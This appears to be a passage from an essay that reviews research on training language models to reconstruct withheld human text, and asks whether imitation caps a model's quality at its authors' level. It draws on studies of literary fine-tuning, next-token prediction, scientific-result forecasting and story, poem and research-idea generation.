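Here r_a(x) is the expected quality of a's answers to question x, g(a | x) is the share of the text on x that a wrote, and the average is over the test questions. Whoever is better on a question must tend to write more of the text on it. For the lawyer and the doctor, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and it falls to zero if they write equally often about everything. Meeting the condition isn't enough. If the doctor were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text on both, the average would be positive, but the imitator would still do worse than the doctor.

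To test this, the researchers divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert different strengths. An expert who was right about a cluster with probability s wrote down each fact in it with probability αs + (1 − α). An expert who was certain to be wrong about a cluster therefore never wrote about it at α = 1, but wrote down each of its facts with probability 0.2 at α = 0.8. With enough experts and α close to 1, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy fell as experts wrote more about things they did not know.

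The condition is very hard to meet when knowledge is rare. Suppose one author in a hundred knows a fact and the other 99 share the same misconception. If each of those 99 writes about it only a fifth as often as the one who knows, the text still contains about twenty false statements for every true one. For the truth to be more common, each of them would have to write about it less than once for every 99 times the one who knows does. Published writing probably meets this condition in some fields and not in others. Lawyers write most of the text about contract law, but people from all sorts of backgrounds write newspaper columns about the economy.

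### Combining what different authors knew

The hardest case is a question that no single author could answer. One simulated expert knows who wrote the screenplay of an invented film, and another knows which award that person won. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on the experts' single facts and on 80,000 combined facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge, so that it could learn what such combinations look like. It was right on 34% of the combinations that crossed from one expert to another, compared with 20% for guessing from simple patterns in the data. Describing the single facts in more varied language raised the score to 37%. The model scored over 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate step, in this case the screenwriter's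 name.

This requires training text with enough examples of facts being combined. If training favors the simplest rule that fits the data, a model will learn to combine facts once that is simpler than memorizing each combined example, which requires more combined examples than single facts. The researchers had 80,000 combined examples and about 54,500 single facts, and the model had learned nearly all the single facts, so 34% accuracy is a rather modest success. Accuracy was still rising as they added combined examples, but each expert can supply only a limited number of them.

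The improvement from writing down the intermediate step is encouraging for reconstruction training, because a policy that writes notes before it answers can write the step there. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step makes the problem easier, since some expert knows each half. However, the policy would have to keep writing notes throughout training, and in the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues on long answers, the notes shrank almost to nothing.

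Combining what different authors know might even produce an ending like the lease argument in the library essay. One writer may know that the council is tied to its lease for nine years, and another that closing a building saves only the costs that stop. A model that had learned from both could conclude that most of the promised saving would not happen, even if no author had written that ending. A reward for closeness to the author's ending would still give it a low score, so the model could have the skill without being encouraged to use it.

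Abreu and colleagues also say their framework leaves out what they call skill discovery. All three of their routes start from what the human authors already knew, and none explains how a model could acquire a new method of its own.

### Choosing better references

Keeping only the best human-written text raises the ceiling more obviously than pooling whatever people have written.

In the example with four essay endings, a similarity reward based on all the authors, with a weak penalty for drifting, lowered the policy's mean quality from 6.6 to about 5.6.

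Suppose the trainer keeps only the essays that end with C, the best ending that any author writes. Under the same reward and penalty, the best policy writes C 96% of the time, and mean quality rises to 8.9. The share of D, an even better ending that no author writes, falls from 10% to under 1%. Selection has made a harmful reward useful, but the reward still discourages the only ending better than the references.

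### Models trained on one admired author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this kind of selection on literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The figures here come from the November 2026 revision. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. For each author, a writer received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen in the new passage. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

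In the first condition, three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions. In the second, the researchers took 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each one's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe the content of each, and trained GPT-4o to produce the passage from the description. This is close to reconstruction, but it used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. The training data excluded the passages that the human writers had to emulate, and the models' output shared little wording with the originals.

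The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The results are odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage and one below 1 means that they favoured the human passage.

| Readers and question | AI given instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
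|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that the trained writers in the same experiment preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the AI had only instructions. After the AI was fine-tuned, they preferred its passage in 62%.

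This is a large change, but the models beat talented early-career writers who were imitating the admired author, not the author. Readers saw the author's original passage only when judging style, as a reference, and not when judging quality. The study therefore shows that a model trained on an exceptional author can imitate that author better than most trained writers can. It doesn't show that the model writes as well as the author, let alone better, so it isn't evidence against the imitation ceiling.

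The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the fine-tuned models had trained on each author's complete works, while the writers got 20 passages and whatever they remembered from their own reading. In the trained writers' judgment, fine-tuning improved style much more than quality, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that rewards resemblance.

Some of the improvement in quality may have come from removing GPT-4o's recognizable chatbot style. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, and clichés were one of the features that marked the first group as AI-written. GPT-4o was presumably trained on a good deal of fiction in pretraining, before later training gave it the chatbot style. Fine-tuning on a novelist's work may partly have restored an ability from pretraining, in which case the particular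 author explains less of the improvement.

### What selection costs

The first drawback of training on a single author is the small amount of text. A novelist with five books of 65,000 words each provides only about 700 passages of the length used in this study. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no correlation between the amount of an author's text and the improvement from fine-tuning, though thirty authors are too few to rule out a modest effect. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, Dhillon said the model still struggled to capture Tony Tulathimutte's style, partly because he has written fewer books and partly because he uses internet slang and changes tone abruptly. The models also had a general command of English from pretraining, so a few hundred passages only had to adapt how they used it. Teaching a policy to reason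 its way to a good ending might take far more passages.

Selection can also remove the variety that averaging needs. For example, one pool might contain ordinary authors who are each right 40% of the time, but whose errors are scattered enough that the right answer to every question is still the most common one. Another might contain excellent authors who all studied under the same teacher, so they all get the same 70% of questions right and make the same mistakes on the rest. Choosing the excellent pool raises the score of a policy that copies its authors' mix of answers from 40% to 70%, but it lowers the score of a policy that always gives the most common answer from 100% to 70%.

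So the right choice of references depends on the reward. With a likelihood reward and answers sampled at temperature 1, better authors produce a better policy. With an exact-match reward or a low temperature, a trainer may do better with weaker authors who disagree with each other.

The chess experiments are the main evidence that this trade-off occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They explain the third network's failure by saying that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The errors that remain at 1500 are more often ones that everybody makes.

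I think this explanation is plausible but not well established. -->

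## Whether predicting a text requires modelling its author's reasoning

Another reply, which does not require changing the reference texts, is that critics underestimate the skill needed to predict them. To supply an author's missing passage reliably, a policy would have to work out how the author thinks, and a policy that can do this for thousands of authors might become more capable than any of them. This claim is about skill, so it could be true even if no answer ever scores higher than the author's own. Practice at predicting human text can indeed keep improving a model past the human level. But training rewards a correct prediction regardless of how the policy makes it, and some methods involve very little reasoning.

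### Why predicting a writer can be harder than being one

The best-known version of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), a short essay about ordinary next-token prediction. Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, was answering the claim that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human intelligence. One commenter reported hearing this claim from skilled engineers at Google. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter essay that repeats Yudkowsky's answer, calls the claim a common argument.

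Yudkowsky starts with a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Someone could write a line by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product. So predicting a text can take more ability than its writer had.

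He then turns to more ordinary text, such as the results section of a scientific paper, which reports experimental results that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People also spend days on an essay that the model has to predict word by word, without drafts. (This matters less in reconstruction training, where the policy can write notes first.) Yudkowsky argues that a model can predict someone's mistakes without being prone to them, as an actress can play a character who makes them. He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human".

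He also thinks that predicting one particular text is harder than writing something that merely looks human. If so, it is harder for a policy to do well under a likelihood reward than to fool a judge that tries to tell its text from the author's. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments, arguing that completing a given text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting the text.

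### Text limited by the author and text limited by the world

Yudkowsky's examples include two different kinds of text. The library essay's author thought of its ending, and a policy with the same knowledge and ability could have written it too, though it might have chosen a different ending. Suppose the same newspaper also reported on the council meeting, and the report ended by saying that councillors voted seven to four to close the branch. The reporter learned the result by being in the room. A policy that predicts the vote from the first half of the report has to judge the councillors, and it can keep improving at this long after it surpasses the reporter.

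When the hidden passage records a fact about the world, a reconstruction reward is almost an outcome reward, so the ceiling argument has little force. For example, if a reporter recorded a council vote correctly, the score for predicting that passage depends on how the councillors voted, not on how clever the reporter was.

Essays and stories, however, are mostly limited by their authors' thinking, and these are the texts for which developers most need a reward. Predicting them can still be harder than writing them, because the policy has to work out which of several reasonable endings the author chose. But some of the skill this requires is predicting the author's preferences. A policy might become very good at guessing whether a certain columnist defending a library would rather write about heating or about children's reading, without getting any better at arguing for the library.

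### What a perfect score would require and what training produces

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism of the essay, in a comment that he copied to the EA Forum on 9 April 2023. He accepts the main conclusion, that learning to predict internet text doesn't stop at human-level intelligence, but rejects the comparison with being human. He argues that part of what human brains do is predict sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel with predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input.

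Kulveit's more important objection is that we can infer very little about what a limited system will learn from the requirements for a perfect score. Predicting winning lottery numbers would take superhuman powers, but trying to predict them doesn't give anyone those powers. Brains and language models both have limited resources, and Kulveit expects them to use those resources where a given amount reduces prediction error most.

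Christiano makes the same point with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard. A policy that can't break it still wins a third of its games by playing at random.

In the later discussion on LessWrong, a defender of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* reduced its claim to the modest one that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after the model passes human ability. Kulveit doesn't dispute this. A reviewer called the question "academic in 2024", because developers had by then added many other kinds of training to next-token prediction. Reconstruction rewards make the question practical again, since they reward closeness to human text in the later stages of training.

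### Recall, style and hedging

A model can most easily supply a hidden passage if it has already seen that passage in training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into the full passage it came from. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books. Apart from an occasional phrase, the summaries contained none of the books' text. They drew 100 attempts per passage and counted a word as reproduced if, in any attempt, it was part of a run of at least five words that matched the book. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.4% of the average book, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

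Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized these books in pretraining and that fine-tuning on real books reactivated the memorized text. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors, and training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect. Models fine-tuned on synthetic text reproduced almost nothing. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, but a reconstruction reward would give a memorized passage the maximum score, even though the policy would have learned nothing about how the novelist plans a scene. A trainer can largely avoid the problem by using texts published after the model's pretraining data ends.

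A model can also raise its score by matching the author's style. In an early example, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. However, training on 100,000 ChatGPT answers to varied queries did not improve the imitators' accuracy on a test of factual questions. Training on answers to similar factual questions improved it greatly, so imitation could teach facts when the data contained the right ones. When asked about a technical point in reinforcement learning, one imitator copied ChatGPT's format of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. These models are now very old, and they imitated another model rather than people.

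Likelihood rewards are especially vulnerable to this because they weight every token equally. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya. People care whether the model can supply "Kenya", but the training score gives as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

Suppose a library ending has 100 tokens, of which five carry the idea and 95 are phrasing. If the policy raises the probability of each of the five from 0.1 to 0.9, which means it has more or less found the argument, its log-probability score rises by 5 × ln 9, or about 11. If it only gets slightly better at phrasing, raising the probability of each of the other 95 from 0.5 to 0.55, the score rises by 95 × ln 1.1, or about 9. A judge that compares meanings would ignore most of the second improvement.

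The policy can also hedge. In Yudkowsky's list of primes, a model that can't factor the product can still learn that every large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. If it gives each of these a probability of one quarter for the last digit, it scores ln 0.25, or −1.39, compared with −2.30 for spreading its guess over all ten digits. It scores better by using a general fact about primes, without working out the two in question. Similarly, a policy can spread its probability over the usual endings of essays about libraries without following this essay's argument.

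The models that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on mathematical proofs also didn't use written-out reasoning to predict them, since the models' notes had shrunk almost to nothing.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict new cases almost perfectly without having learned what produces them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary orbits, where the underlying laws are known. The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

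They then trained the same model a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Someone who had learned Newton's mechanics would find this easy, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions, and the program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a single mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

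Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on move lists from the board game Othello. When they further trained one of these models to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. The model had recovered as much of the position as its training task required.

However, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with the planets to the design of the experiment. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn from scratch which tokens were neighbours, which it did only roughly. When the researchers supplied the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the training inputs, so that small errors did less damage later, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent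 positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

So prediction can lead to either solution, depending on how the trainer sets up the task. The model can continue the curve if it sees a long history, but it has to infer the force on the planet if it sees only a short one. This is encouraging for defenders of reconstruction, but these researchers knew which law they were looking for and could check whether the model had learned it. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how a columnist thinks, and shortening the context by hiding most of the essay would also remove the argument that the policy has to follow.

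### Predicting research results better than experts

Some of the best evidence for the defenders comes from predicting scientific results. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a substantially different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases". The task was to pick the real abstract. The researchers counted a model as choosing the version to which it gave the higher average probability per token, which is much the same quantity as a likelihood reward.

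Fifteen language models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Human accuracy was 66.2% when the researchers counted only the answers with the top fifth of self-rated expertise on the item. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences without the background and methods, which suggests that they weren't simply noticing clumsy editing. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

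It is less clear that the models did this by reasoning as neuroscientists do. The items that were hard for models were mostly not the ones that were hard for experts: the average correlation in difficulty between a model and the experts was 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained small models from scratch on twenty years of neuroscience papers with every text reversed, character by character, so that each paper's conclusions came before its methods and every word was spelled backwards. The smallest model, with 124 million parameters, matched the human experts on BrainBench, and the largest, with 774 million, beat them.

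BrainBench is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that training on experts' text limits a model to the experts' ability. The models learned regularities across thousands of papers that no single neuroscientist had noticed. But BrainBench is poor evidence that prediction requires modelling an author's reasoning, since models did very well on text arranged in an order that no author reasons in.

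Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, set a similar problem in AI research. The task is to predict which of two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, did better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, while untuned models scored close to chance, even with the same search tool.

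On a harder set of 45 pairs in language processing, the system scored 64.4%. The majority vote of five specialists scored 48.9%, and the best specialists on each topic scored 60%. Because the set was so small, the system's lead over the best specialists was only two correct answers. The system also scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished projects, which it could not have read about.

The model was trained on the winner of each comparison, so it learned from outcomes rather than from anyone's prose. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn a great deal from research papers that it can't use until it is trained on the right question. Training on written-out reasoning didn't help. When Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write reasoning for the training pairs and fine-tuned only on reasoning that reached the right answer, accuracy was 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound,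 because a model that is close to guessing will sometimes reach the right answer for bad reasons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem with 11,488 pairs and uses reinforcement learning, so that the model can search for reasoning that leads to correct forecasts.

Results from other sciences are less impressive. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 tasks based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were more accurate when they were more confident.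 It is probably easier to be well calibrated when choosing between two finished abstracts. The ability to predict results clearly doesn't carry over to every field and format.

### Reconstructing the reasoning behind existing text

If prediction doesn't reliably produce reasoning, a trainer can try to put the reasoning into the text. *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds explanatory notes to ordinary documents before pretraining. It first finds the sentences to which a language model assigns the lowest probability given the preceding text. Many of these are unpredictable only because they introduce an arbitrary name or date, so a second model discards any sentence that a reader could not have inferred from the context. The remaining sentences, at most about one per thousand tokens, are places where thinking should help.

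At each of these places, the second model writes several notes, usually 500 to 1,000 words long, on why the next passage follows from the previous one. The method discards notes that repeat or closely paraphrase the next passage. The model then rewrites each note a part at a time, keeping a change only if it makes the next passage easier to predict. If the final note doesn't lower the passage's perplexity at all, the method leaves it out.

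The notes lowered average perplexity on the selected passages from 24.8 to 20.5, which means the typical probability of each of the author's tokens rose from about 4.0% to 4.9%. The rewriting accounted for about a third of the drop. Que and colleagues also trained two 680-million-parameter models, one on a mixture that included the original documents and one on the same mixture with the notes added. The model trained with the notes scored higher on all eleven tests of knowledge and reasoning, by up to 2.07 percentage points, but lower on all three programming tests, by 1.8 to 2.7 points. The researchers think that prose notes in the middle of code taught the model to mix explanations into its programs.

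These are small gains from one pair of training runs, and the model with notes also had about 19 billion more tokens to learn from. Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the model that wrote the notes.

More importantly, the second model could see the passage it was explaining. The entropy limit on prediction applies only to notes written without seeing the text to be predicted, so some of the drop in perplexity may come from hints that the check missed. A note can also make a passage easier to predict without describing how the author came to write it. The library essay's author might have thought of the heated room first, because of a conversation at a bus stop, and built the rest of the essay to lead up to it. A note deriving the heated room from the weakness of the loan figures would still lower the perplexity. That may be good enough for training, since sound reasoning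 that leads to a good ending is useful whether or not the author used it.

### When the policy knows better than the author

Suppose a policy does learn to follow authors' reasoning closely, including their mistakes. In the library essay, the author might twice convert a weekly cost to a yearly one by multiplying by 50 instead of 52. The hidden passage begins with the branch's running cost, £1,200 a week. The correct yearly figure is £62,400, but the author will almost certainly write £60,000.

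A policy that has detected the habit and gives the author's figure of £60,000 a probability of 0.7 earns ln 0.7, or −0.36, for that figure. A policy that favours the correct sum and gives the author's figure a probability of only 0.05 earns −3.00. The first policy may have the right answer in its notes, but training rewards it for writing the wrong one. It resembles the actress in Yudkowsky's analogy, who knows better than her character but still acts out the character's mistakes.

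Alternatively, the policy may never work out the right answer. Kulveit points out that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to repeat the process that caused it. Here that means multiplying by 50, which gives the author's figure without the correct one. Both policies would write the same essays and earn the same reward, so a trainer can't tell from the score which one the training has produced.

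Christiano suggested a test of whether a model does its best thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or reaches its best conclusions by predicting, step by step, what a person would think. He would ask the model directly for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict a person reasoning about the outcome. If the second answer is better, much of the model's ability consists of thinking steps copied from people. He expected each approach to be better in some ways, but thought copying human steps was more useful for most practical work. A model that relies on copied steps can still apply them faster and to more subjects than any author could, but it is more likely to copy the authors' mistakes too.

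The commenters also argued over how to elicit ability that the training score does not require. One pointed out that a model trained only on human chess games would be optimized to predict what Magnus Carlsen would play, while a chess engine is optimized to win. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If the training games name the winner first, a user can start the prompt by stating that White wins, and the most likely continuation is a game that White plays well. He thought a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play this way. The first commenter was not convinced, because the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

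For essays, the equivalent would be to put a label such as "winner of the national essay prize" before each text that deserves it. Like keeping only the best references, this would move the policy towards the best endings that authors write. The policy might generalize from the label to an ending better than any of theirs, but training would still give that ending a lower score.

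## How models trained by reconstruction perform on open-ended tasks

Researchers have trained models to reconstruct chapters of novels, poems, research ideas and answers to everyday requests. The trained models usually do better than the original models. This is consistent with the ceiling argument, since a weak writer can improve a great deal before matching a good one. Testing the ceiling on output quality requires comparing the trained model's work with the withheld text. Only some of the studies made that comparison, and in those the withheld text was better.

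### Chapters, poems and short stories

In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) withheld chapters of novels. They bought 30 books published in 2024 or later, which were unlikely to be in the models' pretraining data, and kept four for testing. For each chapter, the policy received a sketch of the whole plot, a summary of the story so far, notes on the three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. One synopsis for Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods* includes the line that Peter tells Carl his son is missing. The real chapter expands this into a scene where Carl recognizes the voice of a man he nods to in passing but has spoken to perhaps twice.

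The policy, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, doesn't write the chapter. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the plan, and the reward depends on how much the plan lowers that copy's perplexity on the real chapter:

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

Gurung and Lapata call this likelihood reward VR-CLI (Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement). An improvement below 0.05% earns nothing and one of 2% or more earns the full reward, with two levels of partial reward in between. Because the frozen copy is not updated to match the authors' wording, the policy can earn reward only by writing a useful plan. This may be why the policy kept planning, unlike those that Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained on long answers.

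The improvements were small. On the test books, plans from the untrained model lowered perplexity by 0.68% for science fiction and raised it by 0.33% for historical fiction. After training, plans lowered perplexity by 1.68% for science fiction and 0.60% for historical fiction.

The frozen copy then wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them in pairs. Gurung and Lapata estimate that these readers prefer the trained policy's chapters to the starting model's 76.5% of the time. The figure is 64.7% against chapters written from an untrained model's plans, and 90.0% against chapters from a model fine-tuned on the real ones. That fine-tuned model often got stuck repeating itself. Each comparison used only 20 pairs, with one judgement per pair. With ties left out, 11 wins in 17 would give 64.7%, so the advantage over untrained planning could easily be chance.

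The trained policy's gains over the starting model were mostly in creativity (81.2%) and language (80.0%). The two were almost even on plot (52.9%), and the trained policy was slightly behind on characters (46.7%). The lack of clear gains on plot and characters is a little odd for a method that trains planning.

The method assumes that a plan that makes the real chapter more likely will also lead to a better chapter. Gurung and Lapata checked this on 60 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.33 between perplexity improvement and readers' preferences. So the reward carries some information about quality, but it will often favour the worse of two plans.

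Gurung and Lapata found in initial tests that readers almost always preferred the real chapter to anything a model wrote. They therefore left the real chapters out of the main evaluation and compared the models only with each other.

Cai and colleagues used poetry to test RARO, their method in which a critic tries to tell the expert's answer from the policy's. They took about 40,000 English poems published by the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a short request that each poem could have answered. The policy wrote its own poem for each request. On 256 test requests, GPT-5 judged whether the policy's poem or the published one was better. A policy that wrote as well as the published poets would win about half the time.

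The table gives the results for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, together with its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

| Training | Wins against the published poem | Poem score out of 100 | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 54.0 | 44.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 65.4 | 42.3% |
| Likelihood reward | 3.9% | 55.4 | 49.3% |
| RARO | 25.0% | 77.3 | 57.5% |
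| True verifier | – | – | 66.2% |

RARO's poems won a quarter of the time, four times as often as poems from fine-tuning. The win rate rose with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 17.2% at three billion and 25.0% at seven billion, so a larger model might well get closer to 50%.

GPT-5 wrote each request from the published poem, which gave that poem an advantage in fitting the request. Poetry readers also might not agree with GPT-5. In experiments on literary prose by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers and general readers disagreed sharply about the same passages.

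Cai and colleagues also had the trained critic choose among several answers in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers per problem, the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics rose from about 58% to 68.4%. On poetry, its win rate stayed at 25.0% with a tournament, as one would expect if the critic had learned to recognize published poems without learning which poems are better. The three-billion-parameter model's win rate on poetry rose to 21.9%, but with 256 poems the increase could be noise.

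Another policy, whose reward was not pure reconstruction, came much closer to its references. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,388 stories from published anthologies. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored each story on a list of literary strengths and faults, such as character depth and predictable plotting. Training included the human story as an extra attempt alongside the policy's own five, and the policy learned from it when it scored higher than they did.

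For 45 test prompts, a Gemini Flash judge compared stories by many models with the human stories the prompts came from. Rajendhran and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings. The human stories scored 1464, the trained model 1419 and its starting model 1086. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would win about 44% of comparisons with a human story, and the starting model about 10%. The trained model had been trained to score well with a judge from the same model family as the evaluation judge, so human readers might see a wider gap between its stories and the human ones.

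### Research ideas

The withheld text can also be a research idea. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model summaries of two earlier papers and asked it for the insight that a later paper drew from combining them. In their example, one earlier paper shows that deep neural networks can predict promising actions, and the other shows that a program can improve by playing against itself. The later paper introduced AlphaGo, which combined the two ideas to play Go better than any human.

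Gemini models wrote the references, which are therefore not quite the researchers' own words. One model read each later paper, chose two earlier papers that the later one built on, and explained what combining them had made possible. Another rewrote the explanation as a standalone statement. The instructions allowed a secondary technique or design choice, so a reference does not always describe the later paper's main contribution.

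The model that had read the later papers also supplied the reward, by rating the similarity of the policy's insight to the reference from 1 to 10. Its instructions were very strict, since a reasonable extension of the paper's idea does not count as the same idea, and a statement loses marks for proposing a new framework or direction. An idea better than the paper's would therefore be penalized, as the lease argument was in the library example.

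He-Yueya and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,335 examples from language-processing papers published before July 2023. They tested it on later papers from many fields, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. On test papers whose two sources had not appeared in training, the starting model averaged 4.87 and the trained model 6.11. Fine-tuning directly on the reference insights produced an average of only 5.10. Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.57 on the same task, so the trained model's score was 34% higher.

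That lead is weak evidence of which model has the better ideas. The untrained four-billion-parameter model also outscored Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable system. And on the judge's scale, a 5 or 6 means an insight partly overlaps with the reference but misses at least one core mechanism or misaligns its assumptions.

Some evidence on quality comes from SciJudge-30B, a model that other researchers trained to predict which of two abstracts would attract more citations. It rated the trained model's insights above the starting model's in 68% of pairs. SciJudge-30B was not scoring similarity to the reference, so the trained model had improved at something besides matching the reference. However, papers attract citations for fashionable topics and clear writing as well as for good ideas.

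The human studies were small. Two doctoral students in computer science rated 30 pairs of insights for similarity to the reference, and they judged the trained model's insight closer in 89.7% of the pairs that were not tied. They also rated 15 pairs for how clear the idea was and how complex it would be to carry out, and found the trained model's insights clearer and about equally complex. He-Yueya and colleagues compared the quality of the trained model's insights only with those of the same model before training, so their results don't show whether its insights are better or worse than the reference insights.

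### Why a missed match need not mean a bad idea

A similarity score of 6 could go to a poor version of the paper's idea or to an excellent but different idea. It would help to know how hard it is to arrive at one particular idea. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measured this in *Priced Guidance* with an evaluation that works like Twenty Questions.

The model under test tries to recover the idea of a paper it has not been shown. It writes multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model uses a summary of the paper to pick the answer that fits. If the first model gave that answer a probability of p, the answer counts as a hint of −log₂ p bits, so less probable answers count as larger hints.

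In one example, the target idea is the residual network, an influential design for image recognition. The model generates a question about the field and gives the correct answer, computer vision, a probability of 0.30, so that hint provides 1.74 bits of information. After three hints totaling 7.38 bits, the model proposes the right idea. If it had sampled the answers from its own stated probabilities, it would have followed the same path with a probability of 2^−7.38, or about 1 in 170. More generally, Wen and colleagues prove that the model's chance of reaching an idea with no hints is at least the average of 2^−K over guided runs, where K is the total number of bits provided by the hints in a run.

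One study tested five models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. A model succeeded if it recovered the central object of the research and its defining mechanism. The best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of information. Choosing at random among three models lowered the median to 55.8 bits. For Fable 5.1, the lower bound on the chance of producing a typical paper's idea unaided is less than one in 10²⁰. The true chance may be higher, because better questions and hints might lead to the same idea with fewer bits.

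For *SkillNet*, one of their example papers, the first 11.9 bits identified the field as memory and knowledge for AI agents. By 48.2 bits, the model had proposed a shared library of skills that many agents could contribute to, with a language model checking the contributions. It needed about 16 more bits to find that the paper organizes the skills by how they relate to one another.

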